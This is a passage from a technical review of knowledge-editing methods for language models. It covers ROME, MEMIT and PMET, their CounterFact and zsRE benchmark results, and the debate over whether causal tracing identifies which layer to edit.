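MEMIT keeps the general approach but searches for a change to the running vector after the last edited layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *PMET* that this vector mixes the outputs of attention, the MLP and earlier layers, which makes it an imprecise target for MLP weights. They extend the criticism to ROME, although ROME replaces only the MLP output when computing its loss. The distinction also matters less than it might seem, because each block adds its outputs to the running vector. Adding a change to the MLP output therefore has the same effect on all later layers as adding it directly to the running vector.

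PMET optimizes one change to the attention output and another to the MLP output, then uses only the MLP change to update the weights. Li and colleagues argue that attention mostly stores general patterns for extracting knowledge, so its weights can stay as they are. They still optimize the attention output because the search sometimes got stuck when it could adjust only the MLP output.

However, GPT-J adds its attention and MLP outputs together, so a second change gives the search no new directions. And if the two changes together produce the new answer, installing only one omits part of the required shift.

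PMET slightly outperformed MEMIT in a test of 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, but it also changed how the method divides the update among layers. MEMIT divides the residual by the number of layers still to edit, while PMET divides it by the square root of that number, which makes the updates larger. The ablations show how much each change contributed.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
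|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 | 86.2 |
| PMET, optimizing only the MLP output | 98.9 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 85.0 |
| PMET, with MEMIT's division among layers | 96.7 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 83.3 |

When PMET uses MEMIT's division, it generalizes about ten points worse than MEMIT but has better specificity. An edit that is too weak would produce this pattern, and the missing attention part would be expected to weaken the edit, though the two methods may also differ in other settings. PMET's advantage seems to come mostly from its larger updates. Optimizing both outputs instead of one added 1.2 points to the score at 10,000 edits and only 0.3 at 1,000. These results don't show whether PMET's value would improve a single ROME edit.

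The search settings have also varied widely. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) ran PMET on Llama 3 and Mistral with settings carried over from Llama 2, citing the models' similar size and architecture. These settings gave the KL term a weight of 1 and the likelihood term a weight of 2. In the ROME paper, the KL term weighs 100 times as much as the likelihood term, so the ratio between the two differs by a factor of 200. Comparisons between editing methods can thus partly reflect how well the search was tuned for each model.

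*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends ROME's single-prompt control to more inputs by adding random noise to the starting vectors of the prompt's tokens, either for the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. Each noisy prompt stands for knowledge near the edited fact, even if no actual sentence corresponds to it. The paper's module, EVK-Align, adds a penalty to the loss if the edited model's next-token probabilities on these prompts differ from the original model's. To save computation, it compares only the most probable tokens, starting with a few and including more as the search goes on.

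This penalty also reverses the KL divergence, measuring how far the original distribution is from the edited one. In the example above, where "Paris" rose from 0.1% to 10%, it would be about 0.10 instead of 0.37. ROME's version more heavily penalizes raising the probability of tokens that were unlikely under the original model, and the reversed version, lowering the probability of tokens that were likely.

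On GPT-2 XL, the method reached 99.8% efficacy and 94.1% generalization on CounterFact, compared with 99.6% and 95.1% for AlphaEdit, a later least-squares editor. Liu and colleagues report that EVK-Align preserves other knowledge better on existing benchmarks and on one of their own. The results on existing benchmarks are more convincing, because the new benchmark's test inputs are built with the same kind of noise that the penalty uses.

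The amount of noise matters because a prompt with very little noise is still effectively a question about where the Space Needle is. For that prompt, the penalty favours "Seattle" while the rest of the loss favours "Paris".

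## What ROME achieved in its first tests, 2022

ROME's formula can install any pair, so the informative tests use reworded prompts and questions about other subjects. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on two sets of such prompts, an existing collection of questions called zsRE and a new set called CounterFact, which they built because zsRE barely detects side effects.

### zsRE: true facts as questions

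The zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) dataset dates from 2017. Each record has a question with its true answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer is 1958. The unrelated question is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. The score is the percentage of questions for which the model's top prediction is the right answer.

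On 10,000 questions from zsRE, ROME was competitive with other methods but not clearly better. GPT-2 XL answered 22.2% correctly before editing and 99.8% after ROME edits. Plain fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. MEND, the trained editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, reached 99.4% when trained on zsRE's own data, and that version did better than ROME on reworded questions.

The seven editors scored almost the same on the unrelated questions. The unedited model answered 24.2% of them correctly, and after editing it answered between 23.2% and 24.9%, depending on the editor. Meng and colleagues point out that a fact drawn at random from a huge range is unlikely to be close to the edited one. The unedited model also got about three quarters of these questions wrong, so an edit had few correct answers to damage.

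### CounterFact: false facts and their neighbours

CounterFact has 21,919 records and covers 20,391 subjects and 34 relations. Each record replaces a true object with a false one of the same kind. For example, record 1067 changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

| Prompts in the record | Example | Desired result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow more probable than Ankara |
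| Two paraphrases | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow more probable than Ankara |
| Ten neighborhood prompts | "TRT Avaz is based in" | Ankara more probable than Glasgow |
| Prompts for longer text | "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" | Text that fits a location in Glasgow |

For the neighborhood prompts, the researchers searched Wikidata for other subjects with the same true answer, in this case organizations based in Ankara. They reasoned that these subjects are close to the edited one in the model's internal space, so a linear edit is most likely to affect them unintentionally.

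The first three rows each give a score:

- The **efficacy score** (ES) is the percentage of edit prompts for which the new object is more probable than the old one.
- The **paraphrase score** (PS) is the same percentage for the paraphrases.
- The **neighborhood score** (NS) is the percentage of neighborhood prompts for which the old object, which is still correct there, is more probable than the new one.

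The overall score is their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

The harmonic mean is low whenever one of the three scores is low. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 100, 97.0 and 5.5, because it made the new answer more probable almost everywhere. The ordinary average of these scores is 67.5, but their harmonic mean is 14.9.

### The results

Meng and colleagues used 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. Constrained fine-tuning in the table limits how far each weight can change.

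| Model and editor | Score | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.5 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
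| Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Every editor in the table does well on efficacy, so the ranking depends on generalization and specificity. Plain fine-tuning scored poorly on specificity, constrained fine-tuning on generalization, and MEND on both. Only ROME scored high on both, and it did nearly as well on smaller models, with overall scores of 87.4 on GPT-2 Medium and 88.2 on GPT-2 Large.

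The neighborhood score is best compared with the unedited model's, because GPT-2 XL already preferred the wrong answer for 22% of neighborhood prompts before editing. ROME lowered the score by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 points on GPT-J. GPT-J, the larger model, had the higher overall score but lost slightly more specificity.

The neuron-by-neuron editor by Dai and colleagues, which represents the rival view of the MLP layer, hardly worked on GPT-2 XL. Its efficacy was 28.7%, compared with 22.2% with no edit. This result only weakly supports ROME's linear view, because Dai and colleagues developed their editor for BERT and the test used the default settings of someone else's reimplementation.

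Meng and colleagues chose the layers and limits for the fine-tuning baselines by testing them on 50 CounterFact records. ROME edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near where edits generalized best in a sweep over layers.

### Longer texts and human readers

An edited model can rank Glasgow above Ankara and still write nonsense about Gazi University, so Meng and colleagues also had the edited models continue the longer prompts and computed two further measures. Consistency compares the words in the generated text with those in Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. ROME raised it from 31.9 to 41.9 on GPT-2 XL, the highest value of any editor. Fluency measures how varied the word sequences are and falls when the text is repetitive. ROME lowered it only slightly, from 626.6 to 621.9.

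Fifteen volunteers also compared passages about 50 edited facts, with three readers for each fact. They read one passage from unedited GPT-2 XL, one from the model after a ROME edit and one from the model after constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's passage more consistent with the new fact than the fine-tuned model's, but 1.3 times less likely to judge it more fluent. The automatic fluency measure did not show this difference, with scores of 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning.

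One of the edits made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana. Given the start of a sentence about the language people speak in Tirana's twin city, the ROME-edited model produced disjointed news copy about China and the yuan. All three readers judged this passage the most consistent with the edit but preferred the fine-tuned model's English.

The choice of comparison method favoured ROME. Constrained fine-tuning had the second-best overall score, but it was the baseline whose edits often failed to carry over to paraphrases, and free continuations are a harder test than paraphrases. The volunteers saw no passages from plain fine-tuning, which generalized much better.

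### Limits the researchers stated

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. They did not intend it as a practical method for changing models on a large scale. It edits one fact at a time, in one direction only. They did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

The researchers also warn that an edited model will make up plausible facts related to the new one. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for "inventing the first vaccine". After another that put Liberty Island in Scotland, it placed Loch Lomond nearby. The researchers call the second result remarkable because the model connected the new location to something it already knew about Scotland. But the model could have produced both continuations the same way, by filling in things that commonly go with the new object.

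An edited model sometimes invents details that contradict the edit. After an edit that made the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents came from Frankfurt but that he "was born and raised in Hanover".

### What CounterFact leaves out

None of the neighborhood prompts mentions the edited subject. In the Gazi University record, the prompts include ones about a television channel, a bank and two football clubs. ROME's change to W takes full effect when the model reads "Gazi University", so errors are most likely in sentences that contain this name but call for a different answer, such as the university's founding year or the location of a second organization in the same text. An editing method could get all of these wrong and still have a perfect neighborhood score. CounterFact+, a later extension, adds the edited subject to the neighborhood prompts.

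The record also has no other university among its neighbours. "Ankara University" ends in the same word as the edited name, so its key might well be more similar to the edited name's key than a football club's would be.

The paraphrases have the opposite restriction, since they always repeat the subject's name exactly. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested the effect of rewording the subject. They used ROME to edit moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, with the action as the subject. One edit, for example, changed what cheating on an exam demonstrates from dishonesty to creativity. The edits carried over at a rate of 0.79 when they reworded the verb, but only 0.27 when they reworded the action. A new description of the action gives a different key, so the edit has little effect. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, reached 0.93 and 0.86 on the same prompts.

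The neighborhood score is also lenient, since it only requires the model to give Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow, even if the model would answer with something else. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer on neighborhood prompts an average probability only 5.0 percentage points higher than the false one.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such comparisons can miss changes in a model's output. Its authors used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once to Llama 3 8B Instruct, and varied the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving old outputs by a factor of 10,000. The neighborhood score stayed between 87.1 and 89.7, compared with 89.3 for the unedited model. But the share of prompts for which the most probable next token stayed the same fell from 95.4% under the strongest protection to 74.1% under the weakest.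 The experiment used MEMIT rather than ROME, but the scoring is the same, so ROME's small losses in 2022 may well understate how much its edits changed what the models would have written.

### ROME as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new editors to ROME. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) uses it as a baseline for Llama 3 8B, Falcon3 10B and Qwen3 14B. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it as the base editor for models that do not generate text from left to right. One ROME variant in that paper, applied to Dream-7B, scored 94.8% on CounterFact's edit prompts and 72.1% on paraphrases. Liu, Xu and colleagues say that editing research tends to avoid the newest models because those models may have been trained on the test sets.

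ROME's original scores for single edits have held up. In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested ROME on CounterFactPlus, which adds questions that use the new fact as one step of a longer inference. They kept only records whose new object already appeared in at least 32 facts the model knew.

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Inference from the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
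| GPT-J | 100.0 | 99.5 | 79.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 99.8 | 97.9 | 85.8 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.0 | 85.9 | 42.8 |

The results in the first three columns are similar to those from 2022, or slightly better. The last column shows that an edit that passes all three tests usually fails when the model has to reason from the edited fact.

Stricter scoring lowers the other figures as well. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made single edits with a corrected version of ROME and scored them in two ways. In the usual method, the evaluation program supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens while the model predicts the next one, so a mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. The program also ends the output at the correct length. In the realistic method, the model writes until it stops by itself, and another language model judges the result. They used zsRE,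 CounterFact and QAEdit, a new set built from ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited only answers that the model had got wrong. The table gives success on the edited question, in percent, with usual scoring first and realistic scoring second.

| Model | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 96.4 / 74.1 | 99.6 / 83.6 | 95.5 / 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 / 60.8 | 96.5 / 86.6 | 84.5 / 55.5 |
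| Llama 3 8B | 99.6 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 87.7 | 98.7 / 69.1 |

On CounterFact's paraphrases, even the usual scoring gave only 42% to 47%, far below the 99.0% that Jeong and colleagues report for Llama 3. The two results use different test records and different criteria. Yang and colleagues check whether the model's output matches the new answer, which is stricter than checking whether the model ranks the new answer above the old one.

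ROME's lead over fine-tuning has also shrunk. Under realistic scoring on Llama 3, a newer fine-tuning variant called FT-M beat ROME on CounterFact, scoring 91.6% on the edited question and 61.3% on paraphrases, compared with ROME's 87.7% and 49.1%. On QAEdit, ROME scored 69.1% on the edited question and FT-M scored 56.0%, while the two were about equal on paraphrases. Fine-tuning therefore did poorly in 2022 partly because of the variants Meng and colleagues tried. FT-M may still do more harm than ROME to closely related facts. QAEdit might not detect this, because it checks for side effects using unrelated questions from zsRE, the kind that failed to separate the editors in 2022.

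Some recent papers report far lower scores for ROME than the original paper, which had about 100% efficacy on CounterFact with both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports 54.6% with GPT-2 XL, and *ACE* (2025) reports 54.1% with GPT-J and 45.2% with Qwen3. In *EvoEdit*, ROME's fluency also falls to 366, from 622 in 2022, which suggests that many edits had accumulated in the same weights. *ACE* reports only 57.0% for MEMIT on GPT-J, although MEMIT had reached 98.9% on that model after 10,000 edits, so the test in *ACE* must differ from the standard one in some way that lowers both methods' scores. ROME scores are hard to interpret without the number of edits and the rule for counting a success.

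## Which layer to edit: causal tracing and the evidence against it, 2022 to 2026

ROME's formula can change any MLP layer. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL after running causal tracing, which is a search for the activations that carry a fact, and a sweep of trial edits over many layers. The two sets of results seemed to agree, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers store facts. A year later, other researchers compared tracing and editing results fact by fact and found almost no relation between them.

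### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing puts the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", through the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model gets the prompt as it is, and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
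3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one recorded vector back in its place, for example the running vector at "Needle" after layer 15. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Two differences summarise the outcome:

total effect = P_clean(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

An activation vector with a large indirect effect carries enough information about the subject to restore much of the correct answer's lost probability. But the running vector after layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers added, so a large effect there doesn't mean that layer 15's own weights hold the fact.

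Causal tracing needs strong noise. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors and averaged over ten noise samples per prompt. Other kinds of strong noise gave similar results, but with a third of the original strength, the total effect was too small to divide among the layers.

### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The vectors that could undo the damage were at the end of the prompt in the upper layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first location is unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer there. At the second, restoring the running vector at layer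 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total effect.

To find out what puts the information there, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. Restoring ten neighbouring layers together at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs, but only 1.6 for attention outputs. The MLP effect was largest when the ten layers were centred on layer 17. The evidence for MLP layers therefore came from restoring about a fifth of the model's layers together, although ROME edits just one.

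The position of the best band also varied between facts. Restoring ten MLP outputs at the best place for each prompt brought the average probability to 23.6%, close to the clean run, compared with 15.0% at the best single place for all prompts. Part of that difference comes from choosing the highest of many noisy values, but some traces clearly departed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player".

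Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring a vector depends on the MLP layers. They restored the running vector at one layer but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring one in higher layers still had most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead caused no such loss. Early vectors therefore seem to act through the MLP layers above them.

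### The sweep over layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues then made ROME edits at different layers of GPT-2 XL, taking the key from different tokens. Edits worked best with the key from the subject's last token. Earlier or later tokens gave poor generalization, poor specificity or both. Generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, and generalization was highest at the 18th layer, next to the peak of the MLP traces. They took this as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

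However, tracing effects and edit success can both peak in the middle of the model on average even if the trace for an individual fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing it. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that this layer can store the fact, but not that it stored the fact before the edit.

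### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the trace of a fact predicts how well an edit to that fact works. For each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they traced the model's MLP outputs in windows of five layers, then edited the fact with ROME at nine of the 28 layers in turn. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

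They measured edit success by a rewrite score, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Here P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 1% to 90% scores about 0.9.

If editing worked best where the fact is, facts with a strong trace at layer 6 (ROME's default in GPT-J) should be easier to edit there. The correlation was in fact slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in ROME's success each factor explains, in percent:

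| Measure of success | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edit prompt | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| New answer on paraphrases | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Other subjects unchanged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ROME averaged a rewrite score above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Nearly all the variance must therefore come from failures at the last layer. Those failures follow from the model's structure, since no attention remains after the last block to carry a change from the subject to the end of the prompt. Among the other layers, the rewrite score had little room to vary with the tracing effect or anything else.

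Paraphrases are a fairer test because success on them varied more. Tracing results still explained only 2.4 percentage points more of that variation than the layer alone did. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE questions, for wider tracing windows and for locating facts by setting activations to zero instead. It held even for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, which rules out the explanation that every fact is spread so thinly that any layer contains some of it.

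### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Inserting a new fact might be the wrong task to use a trace for. Tracing restores the true answer when the input is damaged, while an edit makes the model give a false answer to an intact input. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, each closer to tracing in some respect, using ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, the trace explained beyond what the choice of layer explained. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

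| Task | What the edit does | ROME | Highest of the four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Makes "Sweden" more probable | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Makes the corrupted run's answer more probable | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Makes "Spain" less probable | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Makes "Spain" more probable | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Makes "Spain" more probable when the subject is noisy | 0.3 | 3.2 |

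Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has the same goal as tracing and uses the same noisy input. Even there, the gain was about three points and came with fine-tuning rather than ROME. An editor who always chose an early-to-middle layer would still have done better than one who followed the traces. The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since deleting a fact seems to require knowing where it is.

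### How an edit overrides a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because later layers receive only the running sum of earlier contributions, with no record of which layer added what.

If layer 10 adds "Seattle" to the vector at "Needle" and ROME edits layer 18, the new value can include a component that cancels "Seattle" as well as one that adds "Paris". If layer 22 adds "Seattle" instead, the edit comes before the stored fact but can still override it. ROME searches for v* with all the later layers running, so the loss stays high until "Paris" outweighs layer 22's contribution. The altered vector may also change layer 22's key so that the layer no longer adds "Seattle". In both cases, the edit only has to take effect before attention reads the vector at "Needle".

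In an example from Benz and colleagues, an edited fact emerged at an earlier layer than the learned fact it replaced. In unedited GPT-2 XL, a token associated with South Africa first appeared among the ten top-scoring tokens for "Elon Musk was born in" at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. This is only one prompt, but it is consistent with the edit adding an answer to the running vector more strongly than the model's own recall does.

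It remains puzzling that edits work at so many layers. Hase and colleagues point out that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the layer where information enters should matter. Meng and colleagues had claimed the opposite, that changing the order of layers makes little difference, to support their conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable. Both groups cite the same 2021 study of BERT. The two claims are compatible if swapping distant layers damages the model but swapping nearby ones mostly does not. That would also fit the finding that edits work across a broad range of middle layers.

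### Directions the model never used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain more precisely how an edit can work in a layer that does not hold the fact. They started from a related technique, which copies an activation from one prompt into another, but only along a single direction. They show that the direction may not represent the city even when copying along it turns "Paris" into "Rome".

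The reason is the shape of W. In GPT-2 XL, W turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so it maps at least 4,800 dimensions of the key space to zero. A key can vary in these dimensions without changing the layer's output. For example, suppose a layer's keys have two entries and its output is the second entry. If prompt A has the key (2, 0) and prompt B has the key (0, 0), the layer outputs 0 for both.

A's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) is the vector (1, 1), and B's is zero. Copying this component from A to B therefore changes B's key to (1, 1) and the output to 1, which neither prompt produces by itself. The prompts differ only in the first entry, but only the second affects the output. Copying along the diagonal uses the difference in the first entry to change the second, which creates a pathway that the model did not use before. Copying the whole key from A to B reveals this, because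 the output then stays at 0.

Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find such directions in GPT-2 XL. Copying along them often changed the model's answer to a factual prompt. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that W maps to zero, and copying the layer's entire key had a negligible effect. In a task about names in a smaller GPT-2 model, they found a stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP weights with random matrices, so the intervention's success can't reveal what the layer has learned.

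Rank-one edits are close relatives of these interventions. If v is any direction in the key space, replacing a key x by x − (vᵀx)v has exactly the same effect on the layer's output as replacing W by

W − (Wv)vᵀ

which is a rank-one edit. Conversely, Makelov and colleagues could approximate ROME's edits by interventions of this form in a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers. They choose v so that Wv points along ROME's column. They are then free to add anything to v that W maps to zero, and they use this freedom to imitate ROME's row.

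ROME can therefore succeed by detecting the subject in parts of the key that W previously ignored and adding a new output in response. Makelov and colleagues use this to explain what Hase and colleagues observed. If they are right, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The middle MLP layers may still store facts, and causal tracing and the experiments that block attention or switch off MLP layers provide evidence on this without changing any weights.

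### What tracing is still good for

Hase and colleagues still saw some value in tracing. Meng and colleagues' traces pointed to the subject's last token, and ROME does work best there on average. Traces averaged over many facts can also identify a usable range of layers, even if individual traces don't.

Benz and colleagues found that the layer identified by causal tracing in GPT-2 XL varied with the wording of the prompt. For the Eiffel Tower's location, it was layer 16, 12 or 20. For the Space Needle, it was 18 for one wording and 14 for two others. An edit has to work for every wording, so such a trace can't identify a single layer to edit. The results did tend to fall in the same region, though the researchers tried only a handful of prompts.

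Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked how much editing would improve if each fact were edited at its own best layer. They used R-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, and tried the layers one by one. The table gives efficacy in percent, first with the best layer for each fact and then with the single layer that was best for the whole dataset. WikiBio is a set of edits with longer prompts.

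| Model | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 89.0 / 82.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0 / 97.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 93.0 / 85.4 |

Outside WikiBio, using one fixed layer loses at most 2.4 points in this table compared with choosing a layer for each fact. The comparison favours the per-fact choice, because the researchers made it after seeing how each edit turned out. Good layers overlapped between datasets but differed between models. The poor correlation for individual facts therefore matters little for editing, provided that the fixed layer works well for the model.

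Average causal tracing finds a reasonable layer to edit, but often not the best one. On WikiBio, editing the traced layer reached 68.9% efficacy in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma 3, about 14 and 17 points below the best fixed layer. On CounterFact, it reached 94.2% in GPT-2 XL. Datta and colleagues report that tracing still beats choosing a layer at random.

One proposed method is faster because it makes no trial edits. For each layer, it computes two gradients, which show how changes to the weights would affect the old answer and the new one. It then sums the dot product of these gradients over a sample of facts and picks the layer with the highest total. On GPT-2 XL, this was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while tracing was sometimes as slow as trying them all. The chosen layers beat the traced ones by an average of only about 2% on a combined score, and on WikiBio one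 of the three editing methods did better with tracing.

### How editors choose a layer in 2026

Tracing is still common, usually averaged over many prompts. *Moir* (2026) traces six models and edits the run of neighbouring layers with the largest summed indirect effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, these layers are near the bottom of the model. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces different expressions of the same rule. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and specific instances in layers 13 to 15. The method therefore edits one group of layers for formulas and descriptions and another for instances. Because this choice relies on tracing to identify more than a rough region, the findings of Hase and colleagues are a reason to check it against edits at other layers.

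*Circuit-Diff* (2026) selects layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B by repeating the 2022 test that holds MLP or attention outputs fixed. It also compares eight candidate bands of layers by using MEMIT to edit the same 1,000 CounterFact records into each.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a newer test of localization on LLaDA and Dream, two models that don't write from left to right. In LLaDA, the average tracing effect and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Two other localization methods closely agreed with tracing in both models, so a better way of locating facts would probably not have helped. The researchers instead chose the token and layers with a sweep that measured edits directly.

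Many users never choose a layer, because software libraries set a default. EasyEdit, a widely used collection of editing methods, applies ROME to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL. This may well be the layer that Meng and colleagues call the 18th, since their layer numbers start at 0. Benz and colleagues note that a trace for the Elon Musk prompt would have pointed to layer 7 instead, and that editing there gave similar results.

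A few methods select layers separately for each edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares such a method with fixed choices of layers in Gemma 3, using a trained network to produce the weight changes. Compared with using traced layers, selecting layers for each input raised success on the edit itself from 95.2% to 96.0%. It lowered one measure of generalization from 93.3% to 91.1% and raised another from 75.0% to 76.3%. Editing the last three layers, the simplest choice in the comparison, reached 94.8% on the edit itself. These differences are small, and neither selection method is better on every measure. A trained editor may also depend on the layer differently from a least-squares update.

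## Edits that leak into other questions about the subject, 2023 to 2026

ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, so the key can't depend on the relation words that follow, whichever layer it edits. The edited matrix therefore adds nearly the same vector e in every sentence that names the Space Needle, whether the sentence is about its location or its opening date. This causes bleedover, in which the edited answer appears where it doesn't belong.

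Only the value vector can keep an edit to one relation from affecting others. It would have to make later layers output "Paris" when the answer should be a city, and leave their output unchanged when the answer should be a year. Such a vector may well exist, but ROME doesn't optimize for it, because the KL term in its loss covers only one other prompt about the subject.

In a toy example, later layers answer each question by taking the dot product of the vector at "Needle" with (1, 0) for the location or (0.6, 0.8) for the opening date. If an edit must raise the location reading by 5, gradient descent starting from zero finds the edit e = (5, 0), which also raises the date reading by 3. Adding (5, −3.75) instead would raise the location reading by 5 without changing the date reading, but the loss does not favour it.

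The shared key also causes problems when someone edits two facts about one subject. A matrix maps each key to one value, so separate edits to the tower's city and its architect conflict. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* describes severe conflicts of this kind and cites MEMIT-Merge, a 2025 method that solves for a single update satisfying all the new facts.

Edits leak most directly into other facts about the same subject, as when the model outputs that the Space Needle opened in Paris. A question about a different landmark can also go wrong if the text mentioned the Space Needle earlier, since later tokens can still attend to "Needle". In free generation, every word the model generates after the name can draw on the altered vector, and each wrong word then becomes context for the next. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give an example from GPT-J in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge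 Editing*. After they changed DeWayne Wise's playing position from outfielder to forward, the model continued "DeWayne Wise is incredible at" with a biography of a Polish international born in Sosnowiec.

### CounterFact+: the edit in front of another question

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts never name the edited subject, so they miss these leaks. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. One record changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. Its neighborhood prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the correct answer is still French.

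The table gives the neighborhood score, in percent, after single edits.

| Model and editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

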